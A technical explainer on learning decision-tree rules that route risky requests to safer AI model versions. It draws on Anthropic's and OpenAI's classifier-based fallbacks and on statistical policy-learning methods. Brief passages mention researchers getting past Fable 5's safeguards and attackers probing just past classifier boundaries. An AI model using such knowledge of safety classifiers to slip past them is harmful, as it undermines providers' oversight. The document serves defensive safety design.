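# Learning interpretable rules that route risky AI requests to safeguarded model versions

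## The routing decision and how providers make it today

In safety routing, software inspects each request and chooses which version of an AI model will answer it. Companies that offer AI models to the public usually run several versions side by side. The *standard model* answers unless a safeguard diverts the request. A *safeguarded variant* is a safer version that receives risky requests. It is often an older model that is less capable in dangerous fields such as hacking or virology, and sometimes the same model under tighter restrictions.

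Either choice can be a mistake. If the standard model answers a person who is preparing a cyberattack, the reply may help that person do damage. If the safeguarded variant answers a student revising for a biology exam, the student gets a weaker reply and nobody is safer. Providers face this choice too often to make it by hand, so they need a rule. The rule may be a single cut-off, a set of conditions that engineers write, or something a computer learns from records of how earlier choices turned out. A learned rule can be short enough to read aloud, but whether it deserves trust depends a good deal on how well harm can be measured, and another AI system usually does the measuring.

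An *arm* is one of the options to which a request can go, here the standard model or the safeguarded variant. The term comes from the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler chooses among slot machines ("one-armed bandits") with unknown payouts. A *routing rule*, or policy, is a function from what is known about a request to an arm. The *reward* is the number a rule should maximize. Here it starts at zero, and we subtract the harm the answer does and a penalty for any helpfulness lost, so a harmless answer with no loss of helpfulness has a reward of zero and any other answer has a negative reward.

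A *safety classifier* is a separate automated system, usually a smaller model, that judges whether text is dangerous. It makes a *false positive* when it flags something harmless and a *false negative* when it misses something harmful. It can give a request a risk score before the model answers, and a routing rule may use that score as an input. It can also judge the whole exchange after the model answers. This second judgement is the *safety-classifier score*, which serves as a proxy for whether the exchange was harmful when no trained person has read it.

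### Fallbacks in Anthropic's models

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, at the time the most capable model it had offered to everyone. Fable has the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5 but different safeguards. Mythos went only to a small group of vetted organisations. Classifiers check Fable's traffic for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, meaning attempts to extract a model's abilities to train a competitor. At launch, when a classifier fired, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, replied instead and the user received a notice. Anthropic set the classifiers cautiously and reported that they triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. Most biology and chemistry requests went to Opus 4.8, with little attempt to separate risky from harmless ones, because the company wanted to release the model quickly and was no longer sure that its older, narrow filter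 for bioweapons questions was enough.

The triggers have since become more specific. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, a help page that also covers Fable 5.1, lists offensive security work such as building exploits and malware, much of dual-use biology (virology, toxicology, drug design), distillation, and a narrow set of tasks in developing frontier AI models. Fortune (2026) reported that the safeguard for frontier AI development originally weakened Fable's answers without notifying the user. The classifiers examine everything the model reads, including files, web results and stored memory, so a document can trigger a switch even if the user typed nothing suspicious.

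After a switch, the user sees a notice, and a label on the reply names the model that wrote it. The conversation stays on the Opus model until the user switches back, and the classifier may well fire again if the flagged text is still in the conversation. A single false positive can therefore leave a user without the stronger model for the rest of a long session. Users can turn automatic switching off, so that a flagged request pauses the conversation and they choose what to do. Developers using Anthropic's API get no automatic switch unless they set one up. By default, their flagged requests stop, which is closer to a refusal than to a change of model.

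Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* describes newer Opus models' own fallbacks. Together, the two help pages give the following destinations for flagged requests.

| Subject of the flagged request | From Fable 5 or 5.1 | From Opus 5.5 | From Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive cybersecurity | Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 |
| Dual-use biology | Opus 5 | Opus 5 | no fallback |
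| Frontier AI development | an Opus model | Opus 5 | no fallback |
| Distillation | an Opus model | blocked outright | blocked outright |

"Safeguarded variant" describes a model's role in one routing decision. Opus 5 can be the safeguarded variant for Fable's biology traffic and also the standard model for people who chose it themselves. It has dangerous abilities of its own that need a fallback.

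Anthropic has changed which requests to Fable 5 are flagged more than once. In June 2026 researchers at Amazon got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases, but *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) acknowledges that it also flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that an August update cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in the company's testing. Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules for what to flag, with detailed exceptions for benign uses, and asked experts inside and outside the company to comment. It then built new training data from the revised rules and retrained the classifier. Questions about symptoms or lab results now mostly stay with Fable, while virology and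 molecular design requests still go to Opus 5.

The 5% figure is the share of sessions in which a fallback occurred, whether or not the fallback was warranted. A session can hold many requests, so converting this figure into a share of requests would require knowing how long sessions run and how flags cluster. The 85% figure is the fall in the number of biology switches. Anthropic verified that the retrained classifier would still "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content, but it gave no false-negative rate for that check. Neither figure is an error rate, and neither measures how much harm the switches prevented, which a reward would have to capture.

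Anthropic defines a false positive as a classifier firing on content outside its intended scope and a false negative as missing content inside it. That scope includes dual-use work, so flagging a vaccine researcher's honest question about growing a virus can be correct by the classifier's specification but a false positive if errors are judged by actual harm. A rule trained to minimise harm and lost helpfulness needs the harm-based definition.

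Fable 5.2, released on 9 November 2026, still shares one underlying model with Mythos, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable, the public version, has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards. Organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos through verification programmes.

### Rerouting at OpenAI

OpenAI began safety routing earlier, to address a different danger. *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (OpenAI, 2025), dated 2 September, announced that ChatGPT would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model like GPT-5-thinking, whichever model the user had picked. Reasoning models spend longer working through the context before they reply, and in OpenAI's tests they followed safety guidelines more consistently. OpenAI was testing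 the system later that month. Willison (2025) reproduces a statement by Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, that routing happens message by message, that the switch is temporary and that ChatGPT will name the active model when asked.

A person whom the router diverts by mistake may wait longer for a reply, and the reply will differ in manner from those of the model they chose. They don't lose capability, because the safeguarded variant in this case is not the weaker model. Switching message by message also limits the damage of any single mistake, which Anthropic's persistent switch does not. A provider that wants to measure lost helpfulness has to decide which of these losses to count.

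OpenAI introduced rerouting for cybersecurity in February 2026 with GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first that it treated as having "High" cybersecurity capability under its own risk framework. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes a two-stage monitor. A fast classifier decides whether the content concerns cybersecurity. If it does, a slower reasoning model places it in a taxonomy that separates low-risk dual use, high-risk dual use and plainly harmful actions. OpenAI used the results to enforce its rules against accounts and send some high-risk traffic to a less capable model, among other purposes. Vaughan's *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (2026) identifies that model as GPT-5.2 and describes a notice that tells the user about the rerouting.

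The system card is unusual in giving error figures for the monitor. Cybersecurity experts labelled a set of difficult examples by hand. On the user prompts in that set, the reasoning model caught 77.8% of the risky ones (its *recall*), and 37.1% of the prompts it flagged were actually risky (its *precision*). On the assistant's responses, recall was higher, at 88.8%, but precision was lower, at 24.1%. OpenAI built the set from borderline cases and from attacks that got past an earlier version, so ordinary traffic should be easier, though how much easier is hard to guess. In a separate exercise, testers spent 2,151 hours looking for content that the monitor should have blocked and found 132 confirmed misses.

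OpenAI accepted the low precision to catch more of the dangerous traffic. Some requests may be impossible for any classifier to judge from the text alone. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a request to find vulnerabilities in "my code", which could come from a developer about to patch them or from someone planning to exploit them. The company responded with a programme that gives security professionals fuller access once they prove who they are, which adds identity to what is known about the request.

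Later documentation describes options beyond routing between two models, including delaying an answer, refusing it, or letting the user choose another model. For certain GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI runs an additional automated check on some cybersecurity and biology requests while the user waits. If the answer passes, it continues; if not, the user sees a message that the content can't be shown. The user may also be offered a retry with GPT-5.6 Luna, a faster and less capable model. OpenAI states that this check will not make Codex switch models silently. If an account's heavy recent use looks risky, all its requests can go through the check for a time. For developers using the API, OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, which covers the newer GPT-6 Cyber, describes errors and temporary loss of access once suspicious activity passes certain thresholds.

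### Three designs for a routing rule

In the simplest design, a classifier gives each request a risk score, and requests that score above a fixed cut-off go to the safeguarded variant. Anthropic's "safety margin" works similarly. In its account of Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers, Anthropic sorts requests into prohibited uses, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign use. It aims to block everything in the first two groups, and it also blocks a large fraction of the low-risk group so that fewer dangerous requests get through. A wider margin reduces false negatives but increases false positives. Retraining the classifier, as Anthropic did for biology in August, can reduce one kind of error without increasing the other, which moving the cut-off alone can't do.

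The advantages of a threshold are that a provider has only one number to tune and can set it without knowing how the safeguarded variant would have answered any request. But deployed systems already use more than a threshold. Anthropic sends different subjects to different models and, for Opus 5 and 5.5, also considers signals about how far an account can be trusted. A provider that uses several such inputs has to decide how to combine them.

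Engineers can write the rules that combine signals about a request by hand. *vLLM Semantic Router* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the clearest published example, an open-source system that extracts up to thirteen types of signal from each request. Some, such as keywords, language, length and the user's authorisation, take under a millisecond. Others, such as the subject area, signs of an attempt to bypass safeguards and the presence of personal data, need a neural network and take roughly 10 to 120 milliseconds. An operator then writes rules that join these signals with "and", "or" and "not". Each rule has its own list of permitted models, and when several rules match, the system picks one by priority or by confidence. A hospital might write a rule that keeps sensitive queries on its own machines, while a software company might write one that sends easy questions to the cheapest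 model.

Hand-written rules are readable, and they suit requirements that must hold in every case, like the hospital's. However, each condition depends on someone's belief about what will work. An engineer may write "if the subject is security and the account is new, use the weaker model" without checking whether the weaker model gives safer answers to new accounts. Liu and colleagues point towards a remedy by describing routing as a contextual bandit, a standard machine learning problem. The signals are the context, the choice of model is the action, and the quality of the response is the reward. Their system can use this feedback to adjust priorities and model weights, but the reward has no separate term for harm.

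In the remaining design, the provider takes that idea further and learns the rule itself from measured outcomes. It records the features of each past request, the arm that answered it, and some measure of the harm and helpfulness that followed. A program then searches a class of candidate rules for the one with the highest estimated *value*, the average reward the rule would earn over all traffic. The candidate rules must be simple if people are to read the result. A *policy tree* is a routing rule in the form of a decision tree, with a yes-or-no question at each split and an arm at each leaf. Its *depth* is the number of questions on the longest path from the top to a leaf.

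A hypothetical provider might route requests using a decision tree with two tests. The first test is whether the request's risk score is high. If it isn't, the standard model answers. If it is, the second test is whether the request seeks working attack code. Requests for attack code go to the safeguarded variant, and the other high-scoring requests go to the standard model.

A search might produce this tree if the high-scoring requests are mixed. Some ask for attack code, which the safeguarded variant is much worse at writing, so switching them removes a lot of harm. Others ask for help finding well-known kinds of flaw, which both versions can do, so switching them removes almost no harm and still makes the answer somewhat worse. A risk threshold treats both groups alike because their risk scores are similar.

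A little notation makes the difference exact. For requests with features $x$, let $h_0(x)$ be the average harm when the standard model answers, $h_1(x)$ the average harm when the safeguarded variant answers, and $c(x)$ the cost of the helpfulness lost by switching. The switch raises the reward when

$$h_0(x) - h_1(x) > c(x).$$

Even a perfect risk score gives only $h_0(x)$. Applying a threshold to it gives the best decisions in some special cases. For example, if the safeguarded variant always does the same fraction $\alpha < 1$ of the standard model's harm and the cost $c$ is the same for everyone, the right cut-off is $c/(1-\alpha)$. If $\alpha$ is near one for some kinds of request and near zero for others, no single cut-off is right for both.

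Something like this happened with the technique that the Amazon researchers found. When Anthropic tested other models on the same material, Opus 4.8 could identify the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5, and every model in the test could reproduce the one demonstration of an exploit. On that evidence, $h_0(x) - h_1(x)$ was close to zero for the requests in the report, and a rule based only on the measured difference between the arms would have left them with Fable 5. The new classifier sends such requests to Opus 4.8 anyway.

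Anthropic has a reasonable reply, which is that the margin also protects against attacks on the safeguards. Many of these attacks are narrow and get an attacker only slightly past the boundary, so with a wide margin the attacker reaches only requests that were probably harmless anyway. Records of ordinary traffic will contain few such attacks, so a tree that learns from those records may undervalue the margin. How much this matters depends on how many attackers there are and how quickly they learn where the boundary lies, and neither can be estimated well from average outcomes in past logs.

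Still, a threshold on the risk score is itself a tree of depth one. If the search can split on that score at any cut-off, the best tree of depth two therefore has at least as high a value as the best threshold under the true rewards. But a provider has only estimates of those rewards, based on a limited number of requests whose harm a classifier has usually judged, so the tree that looks best on the estimates can turn out worse than the threshold it replaced.

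## Setting the reward and collecting usable data

Before a program can search for the best routing rule, the provider has to define "best" as a number and find records from which to estimate it. Let $W=0$ when the standard model answers a request and $W=1$ when the safeguarded variant does, and let $H(W)$ be 1 if the resulting exchange is harmful and 0 if it isn't. In this notation, the reward is

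$$Y(W) = -H(W) - c\,W,$$

where $c$ is again the cost of lost helpfulness, for now the same for every request. Athey and Wager (2018), in *Efficient Policy Learning*, use the same kind of outcome to study how to learn treatment rules from past decisions. Theirs can be the benefit to a person minus the cost of treating them.

The unit of $c$ is harmful exchanges, so a provider that sets $c = 0.02$ will accept up to 50 switches to prevent one harmful exchange (50 × 0.02 = 1). The value expresses how much the provider minds weaker answers compared with harmful ones, so no experiment can determine it, and two providers with identical data could reasonably choose different values. Anthropic has said that it expected its broad launch safeguards in biology to frustrate legitimate users and accepted this because misuse could be catastrophic, which corresponds to a very small $c$ for biology.

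### How much helpfulness a switch costs

Part of $c$ can still be measured. One way to break it up is $c = \delta v$, where $\delta$ is the drop in the chance that the user's task succeeds and $v$ is how bad one failed task is compared with one harmful exchange. Only $v$ requires a value judgment. Independent testers of Anthropic's models have published figures relevant to $\delta$, though several measure something slightly different.

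GPQA Diamond is a set of graduate-level science questions, many of which triggered Fable 5's classifiers. The testing company Vals AI let Opus 4.8 answer the questions Fable declined, and its *Claude Fable 5* (2026) reports a score of 93.18%. The score was only 55.56% when Vals AI counted declined questions as failures, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems* in the newsletter The Batch. Refusing therefore lowered the score by nearly 38 points, a loss that a router with a fallback avoids. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* puts the score of the same model without safeguards at about 94%, so using the fallback lowered the score by about one point, which is less than the margin of error on Vals AI's figure.

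The loss was larger on Agents' Last Exam, a test of long professional tasks with checkable results. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled alone and 17.6% of those on which its safeguards brought in Opus 4.8. These are different tasks, so the gap of about five points may reflect differences in difficulty as well as the switch. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* also gives 15.8% for Opus 4.8, apparently on the tasks that Fable handled alone. If so, the seven-point gap between the models on those tasks is the better estimate of $\delta$, although the safeguards didn't divert them. The overall pass rate of 22.0% implies that the safeguards diverted about 15% of tasks, but the evaluators put the share at about 35%. Agents have improved a lot since June, and Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* lists a top pass rate of 45.9%, so these losses may already be out of date.

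The cleanest comparison comes from Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work. R&D World (2026), drawing on Anthropic's system card, lists 88.0 for Mythos 5 and 84.3 for Fable 5. The two share weights, so the safeguards probably account for the 3.7-point difference. But that difference is an average over all tasks, including the many that stayed with Fable, while $c$ is a penalty for each switch. If the safeguards diverted one task in ten, the average loss on a diverted task would be 37 points.

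Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) allows a rough check on the newer model. A fallback model took part in 23 of 267 Terminal-Bench tasks, and counting those as failures lowered the score from 85.02% to 79.03%. This drop implies that 16 of the 23 succeeded, so a standard model that never failed would have raised the success rate on those tasks by at most about 30 percentage points.

The loss also depends on the kind of work. *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed*, by the evaluation company Mercor, reports results from retesting Fable 5 after Anthropic re-released it with a stricter cybersecurity classifier. The model's score on Mercor's software engineering benchmark fell about 10 points, to 54.8%. Nearly all of the drop came from debugging with data from running systems, where the score fell from 69.67% to 50.33%. Integration tasks lost two points, and professional-services work barely changed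 (43.6% to 43.3%). A provider can set a separate $c(x)$ for each category. A single $c$ is easier to explain, but it understates the loss from switching for people who debug software.

Benchmarks can't measure how often ordinary users encounter fallbacks. Artificial Analysis (2026) recorded fallbacks on about 8% of its tasks, mostly science questions, while Anthropic reported them in under 5% of sessions.

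Combining $\delta = 0.07$ with $c = 0.02$ gives $v \approx 0.29$, so the provider would treat three or four failed tasks as equal to one harmful exchange. That ratio would be absurd for help with a bioweapon, but it is more sensible if "harmful" covers a broad range of mostly minor policy breaches.

### Where the data can come from

To compare rules, the provider needs to estimate the reward each request would have produced under both arms, but ordinary records contain the result of only one.

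The most direct solution is to replay stored prompts offline. The provider sends each prompt to both models and has a classifier or a person judge both answers. No user receives the extra answer, so the provider can include dangerous prompts. Gonuguntla (2026), in *The Replay Gap*, considers this approach sound for single-turn queries, because the query doesn't depend on which model the router picks. However, it requires generating a second answer for every prompt, and it measures only the harm visible in the text, because nobody can observe what a user would have done with an answer they never received.

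Replay is much less reliable for agents, which choose each action after observing the result of the previous one. If a different model takes over halfway, it may act differently, and the rest of the recorded run would then not have happened.

Gonuguntla measured how quickly this occurs in software repair tasks. A small open model, Qwen3-4B, and a larger one, Qwen3-14B, each worked on the tasks alone. Gonuguntla then rebuilt the working environment as it was 30% and 70% of the way through each run, and had either the same model or the other one continue from there. The same-model runs showed how much the actions drift without a switch.

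A safety switch normally goes from a stronger model to a weaker one. When the smaller model took over at the earlier point, its first action differed from the original in 77% of cases, compared with 6% when the larger model continued. On average, only 8% of the remaining recorded actions came before the runs diverged, so a replay would have judged the other 92% in situations that never arose. At the later point, the share before divergence was 39%.

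Gonuguntla also tested a shortcut that uses the second model's own complete run on the same task to predict the outcome of switching to that model. In five cases either the prediction or the real outcome was a success, and the shortcut was wrong in all five. Always predicting failure would have been right in two of them. Because there were so few cases and the original runs solved at most 3% of their tasks, the study gives much stronger evidence that actions diverge than that replay misjudges final results.

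Mid-task switches are common. On most of the biology benchmarks in LatchBio's *When it answers, Fable 5.1 is strong*, more than half of the model's refusals came after it had begun its analysis, typically after four commands. To evaluate such switches, a provider can continue each run live in an isolated copy of its environment, as Gonuguntla did. It can also choose one arm at the start of a session, keep it throughout, and score the whole session.

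Reweighting old logs is unlikely to help with long sessions. If a router tossed a fair coin before each of 50 steps, any particular sequence of choices would have a probability of $2^{-50}$, or about one in a quadrillion, so the logs would almost never contain the sequence a new rule would choose. Logs of a single model are also a problem because, as Gonuguntla points out, actions are free text, and that model may have almost no chance of producing what the other model would write.

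A provider can avoid replay by randomly assigning live requests to the arms, so that real users and environments respond to whichever arm answers. An arm's *propensity* is the probability that a logged request went to it. If a fair coin decides each assignment, the provider knows that both propensities are exactly 0.5 for every request.

Randomising raises a moral problem because the provider would knowingly send half of the requests for attack code to the more dangerous model to count the results. A company that blocked nearly all of biology as a precaution could hardly justify doing the same with virology. The objection is weaker if the standard model currently answers everything, because the experiment would then send it fewer dangerous requests than it receives now. A reasonable compromise is to randomise only where the worst plausible outcome is tolerable, write a fixed rule for the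 most dangerous subjects, and study those subjects by replay.

Logs from an existing router are easy to collect but may be useless for this purpose. Learning from logs requires *overlap*, meaning that every kind of request had some chance of going to each model version. A deterministic router provides no overlap, because its propensities are all 0 or 1. Suppose a router has diverted every request with a risk score above 0.8. Its log contains no standard-model answers to those requests, so it can't be used to tell whether the standard model would have done harm in 1% of them or 50%, even with ten times as many records. A statistical model can extrapolate from requests with lower scores, but the conclusion then depends on whether the extrapolation is accurate.

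Changes to a router create some variation in which model handles a request. After Anthropic's August update, many biology questions that would have gone to an Opus model in July stayed with Fable. Comparing the two months could still mislead if the users or their questions also changed, and the comparison would not cover requests that the classifier flagged both before and after the update. The log must include everything that influenced the router. If the router used an account's trust level and nobody recorded it, the requests sent to each model may differ in ways that no later adjustment can remove.

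### An invented example

In this invented example, a provider tosses a fair coin to assign each of 20,000 single-turn requests to an arm, so about half go to each. It records whether each request concerns cybersecurity and whether the account holder has verified their identity. It sets $c = 0.02$. The table gives the true harm rates, which the provider would not know in reality.

| Type of request (invented) | Share of traffic | Harm rate, standard model | Harm rate, safeguarded variant | Net gain from switching |
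|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber, unverified | 10% | 0.08 | 0.02 | +0.04 |
| Cyber, verified | 10% | 0.02 | 0.01 | −0.01 |
| Other, unverified | 40% | 0.006 | 0.003 | −0.017 |
| Other, verified | 40% | 0.004 | 0.002 | −0.018 |

The net gain is the fall in the harm rate minus 0.02. The safeguarded variant is safer for every type of request, but the net gain is positive only for unverified cyber requests. If the standard model answered everything, the average reward would be −0.014. Sending everything to the safeguarded variant would make it −0.025, because weaker answers would lower the reward more than preventing harm would raise it. Diverting only the unverified cyber requests gives −0.010, the best that any rule based on these two features can achieve.

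The same rule is best for any $c$ between 0.01 and 0.06, so the provider doesn't have to settle its value judgement precisely. People who disagree about $c$ by a factor of five could still agree on the rule.

The invented experiment also harms people. Of the 2,000 unverified cyber requests, about 1,000 go to each arm, leading to about 80 harmful exchanges with the standard model and 20 with the safeguarded variant. The total of about 100 is 60 more than if the provider had diverted the whole group, and 60 fewer than if it had diverted none of it.

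### Turning records into scores

Each record contains the features $X_i$ of a request, the arm $W_i$ that answered it and the reward $Y_i$ that followed. The provider has to turn this into an estimated reward for both arms. The simplest method is *inverse-propensity weighting*. Let $e_w(X_i)$ be the propensity of arm $w$ for such a request. Its score under that arm is

$$\hat\Gamma_i^{\text{IPW}}(w) = \frac{\mathbf{1}\{W_i = w\}\,Y_i}{e_w(X_i)}.$$

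The term $\mathbf{1}\{W_i = w\}$ is 1 if the request went to arm $w$ and 0 otherwise. Dividing by the propensity lets each recorded answer also represent similar requests that the other arm answered. If a fair coin assigns the arms, every recorded reward counts twice. To estimate a rule's value, the provider averages the requests' scores under the arms that the rule would choose.

A *doubly robust score* adds a prediction:

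$$\hat\Gamma_i(w) = \hat\mu_w(X_i) + \frac{\mathbf{1}\{W_i = w\}}{\hat e_w(X_i)}\,\bigl(Y_i - \hat\mu_w(X_i)\bigr).$$

Here $\hat\mu_w(X_i)$ is an *outcome model*'s prediction of the average reward for requests like this one under arm $w$. The bracketed term is the error in that prediction for this request. The fraction multiplies the error by the inverse propensity if the request went to arm $w$ and by zero otherwise. The propensity $\hat e_w$ has a hat because the provider may have to estimate it. The provider should train the outcome model on requests other than the one it scores, a precaution called cross-fitting.

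Take an unverified cyber request from the invented example that went to the standard model and led to harm, so $Y_i = -1$. Suppose the outcome model has learned the true averages, which are −0.08 for the standard model and −0.02 − 0.02 = −0.04 for the safeguarded variant. The scores are

$$\hat\Gamma_i(0) = -0.08 + \frac{-1 + 0.08}{0.5} = -1.92, \qquad \hat\Gamma_i(1) = -0.04.$$

In this one record, switching scores 1.88 higher than staying. If the exchange had been harmless, the standard model's score would have been −0.08 + 0.08/0.5 = 0.08, and staying would have scored 0.12 higher than switching. The standard model does harm in 8% of these requests, so the average advantage of switching is 0.08 × 1.88 − 0.92 × 0.12 = 0.04, the net gain in the table. Individual scores can be far from any reward a request could earn, and only their averages are meaningful.

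The score is "doubly" robust because it is still correct on average when either the outcome model or the propensities are wrong, as long as the other is right. Suppose the outcome model predicts −0.20 for the standard model in this group, when the truth is −0.08. Half of the requests went to that arm, and their corrections average (−0.08 + 0.20)/0.5 = 0.24. The other half get no correction, so the average over the whole group is 0.12, which brings the estimate back to −0.08. If instead the outcome model is right and the propensities are wrong, the prediction errors average zero, so the wrong weights don't bias the estimate. Without overlap, the correction for the missing arm never applies, and the score for that arm is just the outcome model's prediction.

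In a coin-toss experiment the provider knows the propensities, so inverse-propensity scores are right on average. The outcome model can reduce their noise, but only slightly when harm is uncommon. For the standard model in the unverified cyber group, it lowers the variance of the score by about 4%. Doubly robust scores matter more when the provider has to estimate propensities from logs, the case Athey and Wager address.

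Tsiourvas, Sun and Perakis (2025), in *Causal LLM Routing*, applied these scores to choosing among language models. Their reward was the quality of an answer minus a weight times its price. They used two public datasets in which every model had answered every prompt, including SPROUT, which has 44,241 prompts and 13 models. To imitate a log, they randomly selected one answer per prompt, favouring models that had answered well, and hid the rest. They estimated the propensities from what remained, limited the most extreme weights and calculated doubly robust scores. They then trained a small neural network to minimise the reward lost relative to the best model for each prompt.

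Their best router scored 84.97 on SPROUT when price didn't count, close to the 85.99 of a router trained on all the answers. A common method that ignored how the log was produced scored only 66.88. Doubly robust scores account for little of this improvement. Fitting a separate outcome model for each language model and picking the one with the highest prediction, without propensities, already scored 83.34. Using doubly robust scores as the prediction targets raised this to 83.54, and training directly on the routing decision added the rest.

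The simulated log was also much easier to learn from than a safety router's would be. If quality runs from 0 to 1, each of the 13 models had between a 3% and a 19% chance of answering any prompt, which ensured overlap. The task was harder in another way, because the random choice of model depended on the quality of the answers, which the router's inputs can't fully capture. One of the method's assumptions therefore did not quite hold, but the method still performed well. Tsiourvas and colleagues left multi-turn settings to future work.

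### When harm is rare

Good answers are common in benchmark data, but serious harm may be very rare in ordinary traffic. Sample size is already a concern in the invented example, where harm rates are a few per cent or less. For verified cyber requests, switching has a true net effect of −0.01, and an estimate from 2,000 randomised requests has a standard error of about 0.005. In about one experiment in 30, switching would wrongly appear to help this group.

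Now suppose that harm occurs in 1 request in 10,000. A sample of 20,000 would contain about two cases, one per arm, with a 13% chance of containing none. If the safeguarded variant halves the rate, the provider would need about 470,000 requests in each arm to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. That is enough for one comparison over all traffic, but separate estimates for each leaf of a tree would take several times as many.

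Rare harm also changes which values of $c$ make sense. Even a variant that prevented all harm would avoid only 0.0001 harmful exchanges per request, so with $c = 0.02$ no switch would be worthwhile. The provider has to give each harmful exchange a weight of more than 200 or reduce $c$ by the same factor. Either way, which rule looks best depends on a handful of records.

One remedy is to replace the yes-or-no count of harm with a graded safety-classifier score. The score varies on every request, so it carries more information, but it also introduces the classifier's errors. Another remedy is to sample risky-looking requests more heavily and give each a smaller weight in the averages. Suppose half of all harm falls in the 1% of requests with the highest risk scores. The harm rate there is 1 in 200, so 20,000 requests from that slice would contain about 100 cases. The other half is spread across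 the remaining 99% of requests at a rate of about 1 in 20,000. A risk threshold would miss those cases too, and a learned rule has almost no data from which to learn to catch them.

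## Searching every shallow tree for the best rule

Once each logged request has a score under both arms, the provider can look for the policy tree with the highest total score. Sverdrup, Kanodia and colleagues (2020) describe *policytree*, a free package for the statistical language R that does this by exhaustive search. The user supplies the requests' features, their scores (normally doubly robust ones) and a depth, and the package returns a tree with the highest total score possible at that depth.

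### How the search works

A tree of depth zero asks no questions, so it sends every request to the same arm. To find the best one for a set of requests $S$, the program adds up the scores under each arm and picks the arm with the larger total:

$$R_0(S) = \max_w \sum_{i \in S} \hat\Gamma_i(w).$$

At depth one, the program sorts the requests by one feature, such as the risk score. It tries a cut-off after the first request, then after the second, and so on. A running sum gives each arm's total to the left of the cut-off, and subtracting that from the arm's overall total gives its total to the right. The program assigns each side the arm with the larger total there, and keeps the cut-off with the highest combined total. It then does the same for every other feature.

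At depth two, the program tries every possible first question. Each one divides the requests into two groups, and the program runs the depth-one search inside each group. The best tree for one group doesn't depend on what happens in the other, so the program can solve them separately and add the results. The same step works at any depth $k$:

$$R_k(S) = \max_s \bigl[R_{k-1}(S_{\text{left}}) + R_{k-1}(S_{\text{right}})\bigr],$$

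where $s$ runs over all questions, meaning every feature with every cut-off. If both leaves under a question end up with the same arm, the program deletes the question, so the tree can come out shallower than the user allowed.

### The invented example by hand

The invented example is small enough to solve by hand. Only the difference between the two arms' scores matters, so the table shows how much each group would add to the rule's value if the safeguarded variant answered it. That amount is the group's share of traffic times its net gain from switching.

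| Type of request (invented) | Share of traffic | Net gain per request | Change in value if diverted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber, unverified | 10% | +0.04 | +0.0040 |
| Cyber, verified | 10% | −0.01 | −0.0010 |
| Other, unverified | 40% | −0.017 | −0.0068 |
| Other, verified | 40% | −0.018 | −0.0072 |

With no questions, the choice is between diverting everything, which changes the value by −0.011 per request, and diverting nothing. Diverting nothing is better.

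A depth-one tree has a single question, so it can split on either subject or verification. If it splits on subject, diverting all cyber requests gains 0.004 − 0.001 = 0.003, and the other requests should stay where they are. Splitting on verification doesn't help, because diverting the unverified requests would lose 0.0028 and diverting the verified ones would lose 0.0082. The best depth-one tree therefore diverts all cyber requests.

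When two questions are allowed, the program tries each possible first question. If the first question is about the subject, the program can then separate the cyber requests by verification and divert only the unverified ones, for a gain of 0.004. Diverting the other requests doesn't help, whether they are verified or not, so the program deletes the second question on that side. Starting with verification leads to the same rule and the same gain. The program keeps whichever version it finds first, so the order of the questions in the printed tree may simply reflect the order of the columns in the data.

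Two yes-or-no features create four groups, so there are 16 ways to assign each group to one of two arms. Depth-one trees can express six of those rules, and depth-two trees can express all 16, so asking a third question can't produce a better rule.

The real program would have noisy scores instead of the true gains. In about one experiment in 30, noise would make the verified cyber requests appear to benefit from switching. The depth-two search would then normally divert all cyber requests, as the best depth-one tree does, and lose 0.001 per request.

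### What the search costs

Finding the best tree of unlimited depth is computationally intractable in general, but a fixed depth makes the problem manageable. Sverdrup and colleagues give the running time as

$$O\bigl(P^k N^k(\log N + D) + PN\log N\bigr).$$

$N$ is the number of individuals (here, requests), $P$ is the number of features recorded for each, $D$ is the number of treatments (here, arms) and $k$ is the depth of the tree. The $O$ means the time grows no faster than this expression, apart from a constant factor.

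The second term is the time it takes to sort the requests once by each feature, and the first is the time the search takes. Each of the $P$ features has up to $N-1$ cut-offs, so there are about $PN$ possible questions at each level. Every extra level makes the program solve two smaller problems for each of those questions, which multiplies the work by about $PN$. The $\log N$ comes from keeping the requests in order as they move from one side of a cut-off to the other, and the $D$ comes from adding up scores for each arm.

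For 20,000 requests with ten features that rarely take the same value twice, the main factor grows as follows.

| Depth | $P^kN^k$ | Effect of doubling the number of requests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200,000 | about 2 times the work |
| 2 | 40 billion | about 4 times the work |
| 3 | 8 quadrillion | about 8 times the work |

*Fast Learning of Optimal Policy Trees* (Cussens, Hatamyar and colleagues, 2025) reports timings of the package on simulated data that closely follow this pattern. With ten continuous features and two arms, a depth-two search took 0.7 seconds for 1,000 observations and 2.8 seconds for 2,000. A depth-three search took 1.2 hours and 9.3 hours. If growth continued at this rate, a search over 20,000 requests would take about five minutes at depth two and more than a year at depth three.

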